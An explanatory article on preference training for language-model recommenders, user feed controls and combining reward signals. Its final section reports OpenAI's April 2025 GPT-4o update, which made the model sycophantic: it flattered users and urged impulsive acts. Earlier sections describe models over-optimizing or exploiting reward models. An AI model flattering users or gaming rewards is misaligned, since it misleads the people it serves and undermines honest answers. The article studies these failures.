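The simpler calculation gives 2 × 3/6 × 2/6 = 33%. Zhu and colleagues prove that it never overstates the exact probability, so training that lowers their loss also lowers an upper bound on the exact loss. But even if the unseen film's weight fell to zero, the simpler probability could reach at most 50%, and only if the two liked films had equal weights. Training therefore pushes liked items toward equal gains, even when no one has rated them equally good.

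The researchers tested the method on books from Goodreads, films from MovieLens and requests for recommendations on Reddit. For Reddit, they counted everything users suggested in reply to a request as a right answer. The model had to rank the entire catalog instead of picking from 20 items. The scores below are all NDCG@5 for a version of Qwen with half a billion parameters. NDCG@5 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model puts more of the right items in its top five and places them nearer the top.

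| Method | Goodreads | MovieLens | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (BigRec) | 0.078 | 0.066 | 0.104 |
| DPO | 0.039 | 0.043 | 0.082 |
| S-DPO | 0.076 | 0.059 | 0.093 |
| Mult-DPO | 0.095 | 0.065 | 0.110 |

Ordinary DPO did worse than imitation on all three datasets, and again with a model six times as large, whereas it did better in every test by Ouyang and colleagues. The worked example above suggests a reason. When a prompt lists 20 candidates, the model can shift probability from a rejected item to only a few others, but when it ranks a whole catalog, that probability can go to thousands of items that aren't in any pair. Neither paper tests this explanation, and the two also differ in their models and data.

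Mult-DPO beat imitation for books and Reddit requests. For films, it only matched imitation in the top five but beat it in the top 15 and top 20. As with RecPO, keeping information about how much people liked each item helped. Sorting films into four levels by rating instead of two groups raised the top-five score from 0.065 to 0.073, about 12%.

### Unseen items treated as disliked

Most of the rejected items in these experiments are ones the person never rated or clicked, which doesn't mean the person disliked them. Imitation penalizes each of these items only slightly, because it spreads the loss over the whole catalog. DPO penalizes them more strongly, because it lowers the probability of the particular item labeled as rejected.

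Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE*, measured how much the choice of rejected item matters. They used a small recommender, not a language model. It learned from product images and descriptions as well as purchase histories, and had to predict the last toy or game that each of 19,412 Amazon customers reviewed, out of 11,924 products. They trained it with DPO in three ways, changing only the source of the rejected item.

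| Rejected item | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|
| No DPO | 0.0495 |
| A random product | 0.0491 |
| The product the model ranks highest, apart from the right one | 0.0497 |
| A random draw from the model's top 50 | 0.0521 |

DPO made almost no difference when the rejected product was picked at random or was always the highest-ranked one. A random product is usually so far from the person's interests that the model learns nothing from rejecting it. The highest-ranked product is a harder comparison, but it is also the one the person is most likely to want and not have come across, so always rejecting it repeatedly trains the model against what may be its best suggestion. Drawing the rejected product from the top 50 keeps the comparison hard without always penalizing the same product. Pools of 10 and 100 products gave worse results than 50.

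This explanation fits the numbers, but the data are not enough to confirm it. Huang and colleagues could not know what customers would have thought of toys they never saw, so they could not count how many of the rejected items were unseen toys that customers would have loved. The gain of about 5% is also small in absolute terms.

Another approach is to penalize items less when it is unclear whether the person doesn't want them. Ding and colleagues use a small conventional recommender to estimate the confidence that an item is unwanted, and require a smaller margin between it and the preferred item when that confidence is low. This helps only as far as the small recommender can distinguish unwanted items from unfamiliar ones, and it too was trained on clicks and the absence of clicks.

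Real dislikes would be better evidence than assumed ones. *Align³GR* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a Kuaishou method in which the system shows users its own recommendations and sorts their feedback into disliked, neutral and liked. Training starts with easy pairs, which combine a liked item with a strongly disliked one, then moves on to harder pairs of a liked item and a neutral one. Easy pairs are scarce because people seldom press "dislike". The harder pairs are plentiful but less reliable, since a neutral reaction may only mean that the person was busy.

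### When more rejected items make the model worse

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation* that whether more rejected items help depends on how the loss combines them. They trained Llama 2 on music data from LastFM with DMPO, which averages over the rejected items and so pushes all of them down equally. The model picked the right artist from 21 candidates 62.2% of the time when trained with one rejected item, 63.3% with three and 58.5% with fifteen. Its training loss kept falling while its accuracy got worse.

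According to Hu and colleagues, this happens because most rejected items are easy. After a round of imitation, the model already ranks nearly all of them well below the right answer. Pushing them down further still reduces the loss, so most of the training goes toward doing that. During DMPO training, the share of rejected items that the model ranked level with the right answer or above it rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. The model was getting better at separating the right answer from very different items but worse at separating it from similar ones, such as another band in the same genre.

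Another averaging method, MPPO, peaked at 69.2% with five rejected items and fell to 66.5% with nineteen. S-DPO instead rose from 63.9% with one rejected item to 67.5% with nineteen, probably because its formula already gives less weight to items whose probability training has lowered.

Hu and colleagues' remedy, DynamicPO, trains on the rejected items that the model wrongly ranks above the right answer. If there are none, it sorts the rejected items into three groups by probability and uses only the top group. It also adjusts β for each item so the model can change more where the comparison is close. With fifteen rejected items, DynamicPO raised DMPO's accuracy from 58.5% to 66.6%. A simpler method, keeping only the three most probable rejected items, achieved much of that improvement, reaching 64.9%.

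This advice is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that always using the hardest item was almost useless, because the two teams mean different things by a hard item. Huang and colleagues took the hardest of nearly 12,000 products. Hu and colleagues followed S-DPO's practice and started from a small random sample. The hardest of 15 artists drawn at random from LastFM's 4,606 would rank about 288th on average in the model's list, low enough that it is seldom a favorite the user hasn't discovered yet. Both results support using items that are hard to tell from the right answer but not at the very top of the list.

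### Learning from the model's own guesses

The rejected items in DPO usually come from a random draw or an older version of the model. As the model improves, these items stop resembling the mistakes it makes. *Reinforcement learning* avoids this by letting the model produce its own candidates during training, scoring them, and making the high-scoring ones more probable.

*Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a method, called ReRe. For each history, the model generates 16 different items. An item gets a reward of 1 if it is the one the person chose next, and 0 otherwise. The method then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With one right item in 16, the average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the right item gets a training weight of +3.87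 and each wrong item gets −0.26. A second reward penalizes wrong items more heavily when the model gave them a higher probability.

The researchers used a small Qwen model to compare the methods on Amazon toys, Amazon industrial supplies and local businesses on Yelp. The scores are NDCG@10, which works like NDCG@5 but counts the top ten items.

| Method | Toys | Industrial | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
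| Imitation (BigRec) | 0.047 | 0.100 | 0.021 |
| S-DPO | 0.058 | 0.108 | 0.023 |
| SPRec (DPO against an earlier version of the model) | 0.060 | 0.114 | 0.025 |
| ReRe, without imitation first | 0.076 | 0.126 | 0.021 |
| ReRe, after imitation | 0.068 | 0.111 | 0.027 |

ReRe had the best score on every dataset, but on Yelp it needed a round of imitation first. Without that round, it did no better than imitation alone. Tan and colleagues think this is because the model's original training included few descriptions of local businesses, so its guesses were too poor to learn from.

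They also replaced the right-or-wrong reward with two seemingly more informative ones, the similarity between the generated title and the right one, and the score from a conventional recommender. Both rewards rose during training while accuracy dropped, and on industrial supplies the final NDCG@10 was about 0.04, a third of what the simple reward achieved. S-DPO had a milder version of the same problem. The gap between the rewards of chosen and rejected items widened as accuracy slipped. This is *over-optimization*, which means raising a measured signal so far that it no longer tracks what it was meant to measure. For example, a screw with nearly the same name as the one a customer needs gets a high similarity reward even though the customer can't use it.

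The simple reward resists this kind of failure because the model can earn it only by naming the exact item. But it does nothing to solve the problem of unseen items, since it counts everything except one purchase as wrong. The second reward penalizes most heavily the wrong items that the model ranks highest, which Huang and colleagues had found risky.

### Training on live feedback

Companies can show people a model's recommendations and learn from how they respond, which researchers with only public datasets cannot do. Kuaishou has published several versions of its generative recommender, OneRec, and each uses feedback differently. In the first paper, *OneRec* (2025), a reward model selects personalized preference pairs for repeated rounds of DPO, because each user's interaction records are sparse. The technical report published four months later replaces DPO with reinforcement learning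 on a predicted preference score.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) adds a reward computed from users' actual behavior. For each view, the system compares how long the person watched with how long they watched other videos of similar length, so long videos don't score higher merely because they are long. Views in the top quarter get a reward of +1, views where the person pressed a negative button such as "dislike" get −1, and all others get 0. If someone usually leaves one-minute videos after ten seconds, watching 40 seconds of a one-minute repair lesson would probably earn +1, while leaving after ten would earn 0. Because the system does not treat an ordinary view as a rejection, it avoids much of the problem with unseen and ignored items, but it discards most of the data.

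Kuaishou compared this reward with the learned reward model in A/B tests. The figures below are for its main app and show changes from the first version of OneRec, which also had a different network design.

| Measure | Learned reward model | Live feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% |
| Follows | +7.3% | +2.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% |
| Shares | +12.0% | +0.8% |

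Kuaishou's engineers compared two rewards using the same users and stock of videos. The learned reward combined several kinds of user reaction, and the model trained on it drew more of each. The live reward consisted mainly of watch time, and the model trained on it led users to spend slightly more time in the app. The engineers conclude that different rewards produce different preferences in the model.

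As with ReRe, OneRec learned more from feedback on its own recommendations. Comments fell by 5.0% when Kuaishou trained the model only on reactions to videos chosen by the company's older system, but rose by 6.4% when about the same amount of data included reactions to OneRec's own choices.

The engineers prefer live feedback partly because a recommender can learn to exploit a learned reward model's prediction errors. *OneSearch-V2* (2026), which describes a generative search system, gives the same reason for dropping its separate reward model. Live feedback avoids those errors, but a model trained on long views can still learn to favor videos that people watch on impulse. In a week-long test of the full system, time in the app rose by 0.47%, while Kuaishou's measure of seven-day retention rose by only 0.07%. In a separate test group where the new model handled every request, views of videos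 with little or no track record fell by 45%. The report does not establish how much of that drop came from the reward rather than the rest of the design, but a system that learns from reactions gets little signal to favor videos that nobody has reacted to yet.

Baidu's experience favors building preference pairs from a learned model's predictions rather than directly from clicks. *From Prompting to Alignment* (2025) describes how its search assistant learned to suggest queries that users might click. The obvious method was to pair suggestions that someone clicked with suggestions that nobody clicked. The engineers also trained a small model to predict click rates and built pairs from its predictions. The first three columns of results show changes in click rate as estimated by that same model, and the last shows the average rise in a seven-day A/B test.

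| Task | DPO on raw clicks | DPO on predicted click rates | Repeated rounds of the latter | Rise in the live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three follow-up questions | −0.5% | +104% | +120% | +63% |
| About eight ways to refine a piece of writing | +0.8% | +40% | +56% | +24% |
| One hint in the search box | +7.2% | +65% | +78% | +42% |

Whether a person clicks on a suggestion is largely a matter of chance, which a predictor averages out over millions of cases. Raw clicks helped most in the task with only one suggestion, where no others could confuse the comparison. But the live gains were about half of what the predictor had predicted. Baidu's engineers say this is because the predictor had learned from clicks on ordinary suggestions and could not judge extreme ones well. It also favored long suggestions and near-duplicates, so the engineers had to match the lengths within each pair and filter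 out repetitions.

The two companies' results are compatible because Kuaishou kept only the clearest reactions from an enormous number of views, so it could use them directly, while Baidu tried to learn from every click and every missing click. Both found that the model took on the biases of whatever scored it.

Many services cannot use DPO. *ToolRec* (2026), which describes query suggestions for an assistant that runs on users' own devices, left DPO out of its comparison because live data almost never contains a good and a bad suggestion for exactly the same situation. It compared methods that need only single examples. In an April 2026 test, its own method raised clicks by 4.7% over the untuned model. All the methods tested made the suggestions less relevant to the conversation, but its own reduced relevance the least.

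### What these tests measure

The live tests measure clicks, comments and time spent. The tests on public datasets hide one of a person's past actions and check whether the model can predict it. No one asked users in either kind of test whether the new recommendations were better. Kuaishou's questionnaire project, described in the previous section, shows that asking them is possible.

Testing whether a model can predict a hidden choice is easy to do and repeat, and a model that always fails is unlikely to be useful. But the right answer is whatever the person picked from the items they had come across, often through an earlier recommender. A film they would have loved but never heard of therefore counts as wrong, while a disappointing sequel they watched out of habit counts as right. Ouyang and colleagues reduce the second problem by counting only highly rated items as right answers where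 ratings exist. Good suggestions that the person had never come across still count as wrong, and this problem is worst for the recommendations people most need help finding.

The result also depends on the alternatives in the test. Ouyang and colleagues mixed the right answer with 19 random items, most of which would be easy to rule out for anyone who knew the person's taste. A real feed has to choose among hundreds of videos that all passed an earlier selection. A model that picks the right film from 20 in 35% of cases has learned something about the viewer, but finding out whether the viewer would prefer its list to their current one would require showing them both.

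## Requests in the user's own words

Viewers can also tell a recommender what they want without being asked in a test or survey. Suppose someone writes "fewer disaster videos, keep my local paper" and then watches a disaster video to the end. The platform can treat the request as a rule that later viewing cannot change, or as one more piece of evidence about the person's tastes, which later viewing can outweigh.

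### A rule or one more piece of evidence

Trattner describes someone whose friend is being tested for a serious illness. For two weeks, the person reads extensively about the illness, watches explainer videos and opens headlines about new treatments. Then the results are reassuring and both friends move on, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness.

Suppose the person asks the feed to stop showing videos about the illness. The platform could treat the request as evidence and, for example, lower the score of every such video by 1.0, then add 0.2 each time the person finishes one. Or it could treat the request as a rule and remove those videos before ranking, much as X removes posts from blocked accounts.

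| Videos on the illness finished since the request | Change in score, request as evidence | Request as a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | Excluded |
| 1 | −0.8 | Excluded |
| 3 | −0.4 | Excluded |
| 5 | 0 | Excluded |
| 8 | +0.6 | Excluded |

Five finished videos about the illness cancel the request, and after eight the topic scores higher than it did before the person asked. If the person finishes one a day, the request lasts less than a week. The later views will probably come closer together, because the feed shows more of these videos as their score recovers, which gives the person more chances to finish one.

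Adding and subtracting fixed amounts is a crude way to weigh evidence, and a more precise method would use probabilities. Suppose the system starts with an 80% probability that the person wants videos about the illness, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that people who don't want these videos are 20 times as likely to make such a request as people who do. The request then lowers the odds to 4 to 20, a probability of 17%. If people who want a subject are twice as likely to finish a video on it as people who don't, five finished videos multiply the odds by 2⁵ = 32, which raises the probability that the person wants more to 86%.

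The doubling may be reasonable for ordinary viewing, but it is a poor assumption about someone who has just asked not to see a subject. Trattner points out that people finish videos because they enjoy them, because the videos frighten them, or to check whether they are true. If, after such a request, people who want the subject are only 1.1 times as likely to finish a video as people who don't, five finished videos raise the estimate from 17% to just 24%. A system can therefore treat a request as evidence without letting a week of viewing override it. A platform could measure this ratio by surveying people who made a request and then watched anyway.

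Even so, the person cannot tell when the request will stop working, which is Trattner's main objection to treating an explicit correction as just another signal.

A reset doesn't solve the problem either. Instagram lets people clear their recommendations, but the feed then personalizes again from their new interactions. In the example above, a reset would set the illness's score back to zero, and the next video about it that the person finished would add 0.2. The reset would also erase what the system had learned about puppies and bicycle repair, which the person may have wanted to keep.

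### Scope, duration and priority

The request "Fewer disaster videos, keep my local paper" is ambiguous. When the local paper posts a video of a flooded high street, both halves of the request apply. The person may want the paper's reporting whatever the subject, or may want everything from the paper except floods. Trattner recommends that the interface show how the system interpreted a request and let the user correct it. A reply such as "fewer disaster videos from accounts you don't follow" would let the user catch a misunderstanding before it affected the feed for weeks.

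A request's scope also includes which parts of the service it applies to. A person who pauses recommendations about an illness may still want to find an article about it through search or see a friend's posts about it. Trattner would therefore apply such requests only to unsolicited recommendations, and not to accounts the person chose to follow, unless the person asks otherwise.

A person may want to see less of a subject, pause it for a month or exclude it until further notice, and only they know which they mean. The illness calls for an exclusion with no fixed end. Someone avoiding spoilers for a television series needs a few days or weeks. If the person has chosen a month-long pause, reading one related article should not end it early.

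Deciding what takes priority is harder, because requests can conflict with each other as well as with behavior. Someone might ask for less football in March and for news of the town's football club in May. The later request is probably an exception to the earlier one, but a system that follows only the newest instruction might bring all football back. A request for more of something should not override the platform's rules on harmful content. After those rules, it seems reasonable to rank what a person has explicitly excluded above any interest the system has inferred, since the person excluded it to correct that inference.

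There is a good case for letting later behavior revise some requests. People make requests in a passing mood and forget about them, and sometimes they describe the viewer they would like to be. Circumstances also change. If the friend's illness returns six months later, the person may badly want the explainers that the feed is still hiding. A rule makes this mistake hard to discover, because a feed that never shows a subject collects no sign that the person wants it again. Few people use controls, so a platform can't count on them to update old instructions.

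Trattner proposes keeping both treatments and labeling them clearly. An explicit pause or removal would hold for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changed it, while a softer "show less" could adapt to behavior. That seems right, and a platform could also respond to behavior during a pause by asking the user a question. If someone searches for the illness several times, for example, the app could ask whether to lift the pause. The person would still decide, but the question would occasionally interrupt them about a subject they may have hoped not to think about.

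Neither treatment can be more accurate than the classifier that labels the videos. If the feed used to show 20 videos a week about the illness and the classifier recognizes 90% of them, two a week will still get through a strict rule, and the person may conclude that the platform ignored the request. A more sensitive classifier would catch more of these videos but would also remove videos on other subjects, such as a comedy sketch set in a hospital.

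When a platform removes a subject from someone's feed, it also has to fill the space. The replacements could come from accounts the person follows, topics they have chosen or whatever is broadly popular. Trattner argues that platforms should explain which of these they will use. Someone who asks to stop seeing posts about an illness may not be better off if generic celebrity clips replace them.

### What the platforms offer

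Instagram introduced Your Algorithm, a control for Reels, in December 2025 and extended it to the main feed and Explore in June 2026 (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches 'Your Algorithm' on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*). It shows people the interests that Instagram has inferred from their activity and lets them add or remove topics. Social Media Today reports that tapping a topic shows example videos, so people can check which videos the system matches to a topic before they rely on it.

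The check is useful because the labels can be wrong. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* describes a reporter who added "snowboarding" and soon afterwards found a clip with that label at the top of Reels, but the clip showed freestyle skiing. This was one person's trial, but it suggests that Instagram acts on a new topic quickly and that the remaining difficulty is partly in classifying clips correctly.

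A list of topics also limits what people can ask for. Bell (2026) noted in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that when the control reached Instagram's main feed, users still could not ask for more posts from accounts they follow. Hutchinson (2026) made a similar complaint in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* about the company's later experiments, which made the topic panel easier to reach but did not address some of users' biggest requests. Yet Instagram presents the feature as a remedy for a loss of choice. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces a text, apparently by Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, according to which the main feed on every major app now consists mostly of accounts people never decided to follow.

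Threads lets users request changes to their feed in full sentences through Dear Algo, a feature described in Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). A user writes "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by what they want to see more or less of, and the feed adjusts for three days. Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. The feature launched in February 2026 in the United States, New Zealand, Australia and the United Kingdom.

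Meta's examples are a live basketball game and a television show the user hasn't caught up on yet. A request that lasts three days suits the game, but posts about the illness would be back by the end of the week. Few people would want to say publicly that they had been reading about the illness. Because friends can see these requests, some may be partly for show, as likes are.

A temporary request can have lasting effects if the main ranking model learns from what people watch while the request is active. Three days of podcast posts would give the model clicks and likes on podcasts to learn from. A request to see less of a subject produces no such record. Temporary requests may therefore do more to add interests than to remove them.

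Facebook's version, from October 2026, combines the list of topics with a written prompt. According to Sunil, Meta told users that its language models can take account of the "interests, context, and intent" behind a request and that recommendations adapt within the same session. Hutchinson adds that Facebook may ask a follow-up question after someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested". The answer could settle ambiguities like the one over the cousin's new convertible.

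Meta combines these instructions with its other signals, so it treats them as evidence. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that a newly added interest gets extra weight for a limited period. A temporary boost is a sensible way to introduce a subject. If the system has no record of how a person reacts to pottery videos, for example, it can show some, and the person's reactions can eventually replace the request. The same design would work badly for a request to remove a subject. If the feed stopped showing content about the illness, there would be no new reactions to replace the request. Once the request's weight faded, the ranking would again rely on the two weeks of anxious viewing that the person wanted it to disregard.

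Users cannot tell from these disclosures how much a request counts. PhoneArena noted that Instagram described Your Algorithm as based on AI without explaining what that meant. A published weight would soon be out of date. A platform could instead promise a result, such as no recommended videos on a subject for 30 days, which would mean the same thing even after its engineers replaced the model.

If engineers treat requests like any other signal and search for the weights that most improve a goal metric, the weight given to requests depends on that metric. People who ask for fewer videos of car-park fights may well watch less once they see fewer of them. A test judged by watch time would then favor giving their requests little weight, even if all of them were happier with the result.

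TikTok offers keyword filters and a topic control called Manage Topics. According to Trattner, the company states that the topic controls do not eliminate subjects entirely. Some users want more than that, but TikTok at least warns them not to expect the controls to work as strict rules.

Meta's services do have controls that act as rules, though mostly for accounts and separate feeds. Meta's *User Control* lists muting, which hides a person's posts, and custom feeds on Threads, which show posts on chosen topics or from chosen people. Rules about accounts are easier to enforce than a request about disaster videos, because the system has a record of who posted something but has to estimate what it is about. Custom feeds also avoid conflict with the main feed's other signals, because they are separate from it.

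Bluesky, a smaller social network, is testing a more ambitious version of the same idea. MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app* reports that Bluesky's app Attie generates a feed from people's written prompts and their activity across the web. A request on Facebook modifies an existing feed, while a prompt on Attie helps define the feed from the start. Because Attie also uses past activity, a person's prompt can still conflict with their habits. The article suggests that many of Bluesky's existing users aren't keen on the app.

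### Audits of whether controls work

Outside researchers have mostly tested buttons, which are older than written requests. The best-known audit is *Does This Button Work?*, published in 2022 by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox. More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button to YouTube. Depending on the volunteer's group, pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in the control group, nothing. Mozilla then compared the groups by how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the ones people had rejected.

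| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

"Don't recommend channel" had the clearest scope of the buttons and worked best. YouTube can exclude a channel without guessing what the viewer objected to. The button still prevented fewer than half of the unwanted recommendations, presumably because other channels post similar videos. YouTube replied that its controls deliberately do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, since this could create echo chambers. That policy is defensible, but viewers who press "Not interested" have no reason to expect it.

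A later audit got much better results from the "Not interested" button, the weakest in Mozilla's test. For *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic, then tested methods of removing that topic from the recommendations. Repeatedly pressing "Not interested" on the home page worked best, removing 88% of the recommendations on the topic on average. None of the methods had much effect on the recommendations that appear beside a video. In a survey of 300 American adults who used YouTube, 44% did not know that the button existed.

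The two audits measured different things. Mozilla's volunteers had years of viewing history and kept watching as usual, so each press of the button was a small part of the evidence about what they liked. The automated accounts had a short history on a single topic and then only rejected it. YouTube may also have changed between the two studies. Together, the audits suggest that persistent feedback can work when nothing contradicts it, and that an occasional press by an ordinary viewer does far less. This is what one would expect if YouTube treats the button as evidence, although neither audit tested that directly.

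A direct test would have to vary what happens after the request. Researchers could set up three groups of accounts that all watch the same videos about an illness. Two groups would then ask to see no more, and one of those two would go on to find five more videos on the subject through search and finish them. If the system treats the request as a rule, it should keep the subject out of recommendations for both groups that made the request. If it treats the request as evidence, it should recommend the subject again to the accounts that kept watching. The third group, which makes no request, is necessary because the recommendations might fade without one.

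Trattner proposes tests along these lines, asking whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed endpoint and whether "show less" reduces its frequency against a suitable baseline. Written requests would take more work to test, because people can ask for the same thing in many ways. An audit would need to try "fewer disaster videos", "I'm sick of floods" and "less doom, please", and check what else disappeared along with the flood videos. Such tests would show whether a control works as described but, as Trattner acknowledges, not whether it improves anyone's mental health or reduces polarization.

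### The European rules

The European Union already requires some user control over recommendations, but Trattner's summary of the law shows that it leaves a lot open. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires the platforms it covers to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and how users can influence them. Where a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to reach and change that setting directly. Under Article 38, the largest platforms and search engines must offer, for each recommender, at least one option that does not rely on profiling, meaning on data about the individual user. People can therefore leave the personalized feed, but this doesn't help someone who wants to keep it without posts about the illness, and neither article creates a general right to a full reset. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors do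 recommend complete and permanent resets, as well as feedback with swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission takes them into account when it assesses whether platforms meet their duty to protect minors. Trattner would extend this focus on lasting effects to users of all ages, possibly through the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission is still preparing.

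### Learning from comments and reviews

Most of what people write on a platform is addressed to other users rather than to the recommender, such as reviews for shoppers and comments for viewers. This text often contains reasons that a rating leaves out. Someone who gives a bicycle repair lesson three stars might add that the instructions were excellent but the music made them hard to hear. From the rating alone, the system would predict moderate interest in similar lessons. Using the review, it could recommend lessons on the same subject with quieter music.

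An ordinary ranking score discards this information. "This saved me a trip to the shop" and "this will wreck your brakes" each count as one comment and raise the predicted probability of comments on similar videos. X's trouble with angry replies, described earlier, came from counting replies in the same way. A language model that read the text could treat the first comment as approval and the second as a warning. It could also summarize a person's past reviews as a short description of their tastes, which the recommender would use alongside their clicks. Current recommenders built on language models still rely mainly on item descriptions and make little use of what users write about the items.

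Older research gives some reason for caution. In *How Useful Are Reviews for Recommendation?* (2020), Noveen Sachdeva and Julian McAuley re-examined methods that learn from review text as well as ratings. In several cases, the newest methods did no better than simpler baselines, even though reviews explain people's opinions and so ought to help predict them. Some of the reported gains came from comparing results across experiments with different settings. These methods predate today's language models, which are much better at understanding a review. Part of the problem may also be that the methods were tested on predicting star ratings. Knowing that someone dislikes loud music might add little to a prediction of their next rating, but still be exactly what a feed needs to choose between two repair lessons.

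Someone who types a request into Facebook's prompt knows that it will change their feed, but someone who comments to console a friend under a post about an illness doesn't expect to get more posts about it. If people learn that the recommender uses their comments, some will change what they write, as listeners in the music experiment changed their likes once they knew that likes counted. A platform could reduce these problems by using comments only to interpret reactions it already records, and by asking people before it turns anything they wrote to someone else into a lasting preference.

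## What happens when many signals are combined

A platform that starts to learn from comments or written requests rarely stops learning from likes and watch time. It adds a term to the ranking score, or a reward to a model's training, and usually leaves the existing weights unchanged. The older signals still lose influence, because the total determines what the user sees.

### How a new signal changes the effect of the others

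Suppose someone asks a chat assistant whether their business plan is any good, and the assistant could give a frank answer or a flattering one. The main reward, based on paid raters' judgments, is 0.20 higher for the frank answer. The developers then add three signals from users: thumbs-up, hearts, and whether the person keeps chatting. Each is 0.5 higher for the flattering answer and has a weight of 0.15, so each reduces the frank answer's lead by 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075.

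| New signals in use | Lead of the frank answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.200 |
| Any one | 0.125 |
| Any two | 0.050 |
| All three | −0.025 |

The three signals together favor flattery by 0.225, which is enough to reverse the choice even though nobody changed the weight on the main reward. A team that tests each new signal alone will find that the frank answer still leads by 0.125 and conclude that all three are safe. If the team instead removes one signal at a time from the full set, the frank answer wins every time, so each signal appears responsible for the reversal. Both sets of tests are accurate. No single signal caused the reversal, because the signals' effects add up in the score and the choice changes only when the total crosses a threshold.

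Training can also exaggerate a small lead. Many reinforcement learning methods, including ReRe, scale rewards by the standard deviation within each group of answers. With only two answers in the group, the better one always gets the same positive training weight, however narrow its lead. Flattery's lead of 0.025 would then push the model as hard as the frank answer's lead of 0.20 did before. In *GDPO*, a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out a related loss of information. An answer that earns two rewards gets the same training weight as an answer that earns one, if the other answer in the group earns nothing. To fix this, they normalize each reward separately before adding them up, which doubles the training weight of the answer that earned both.

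In larger groups, a signal's influence depends on how widely it varies. If the main reward is the only one and has a standard deviation of 1, an answer one point above average gets a training weight of 1. Adding an unrelated signal that varies just as much raises the standard deviation of the sum to √2, so the same point on the main reward contributes only 0.71 to the weight. If the new signal's standard deviation is 3, the point contributes 0.32. *Decomposer* (2026), which describes a model that turns music into computer programs, warns that high-variance rewards can dominate even when the others have substantial weights.

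### Why the best weights are hard to estimate

*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) derives the best weights for a simple case in which a user benefits when the more valuable of two items ranks first. Each signal has a *value-faithfulness* F, which is how much more likely the user is to take the action on the better item, and a variance V, which measures the random error in predicting the action. The best weight for users on each signal is proportional to F/V.

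Suppose a favorable survey answer has an F of 0.30 and a V of 6, while a like has an F of 0.10 and a V of 1. The best weight is then 0.05 for the survey answer and 0.10 for the like. The survey answer is three times as faithful but gets half the weight, because the platform has too few survey answers to predict them well. As more come in, the survey answer's V falls and its best weight rises.

The formula assumes that errors in predicting different signals are unrelated. If three signals always have the same errors, they amount to one signal counted three times, and each should get a third of the weight it would get alone. The thumbs-up, hearts and continued chatting in the example come close to this. All three favor flattery equally, so together they act like one signal with a weight of 0.45, and testing a single signal at 0.15 would not reveal this.

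Platforms seldom know F either, since measuring it requires knowing what users value, so they often look instead for the weights that most increase retention. Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to do this. Experiments have to be large and long, so a platform can try only a few combinations of weights, and ten signals with three candidate weights each give 59,049 combinations. Records of past behavior are plentiful but misleading. For example, people who comment a lot may return often because they are sociable, in which case showing other users more posts that attract comments would not make those users return more often.

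Even a correct set of weights may not have the intended effect in training. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to obtain than another, a model often learns to maximize the easy one regardless of the weights.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT is the best-known case of a system whose behavior changed in an unintended way after its developers combined several changes. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

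OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals. Its engineers often test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one model. One update changed how the model used feedback from users, its memory of earlier conversations and newer data. It also added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, since it sometimes favors agreeable answers.

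This resembles the worked example, except that OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of people who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy specifically, and the company released the model. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so OpenAI was partly judging the model by a signal it had just trained the model to improve.

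By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI called its explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy an early assessment and published no test that isolated the cause. Isolating it would have required retraining the model twice, once without the thumbs reward and once with that reward but without the other changes. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which could mean either that a new reward had too much weight or that an old one had too little.

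Later reporting suggests that the April reward was only part of the explanation. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times report published in The Star, places one of the first warning signs in March, when OpenAI's leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The emails are weak evidence about how the model behaved, but they came before the April update.

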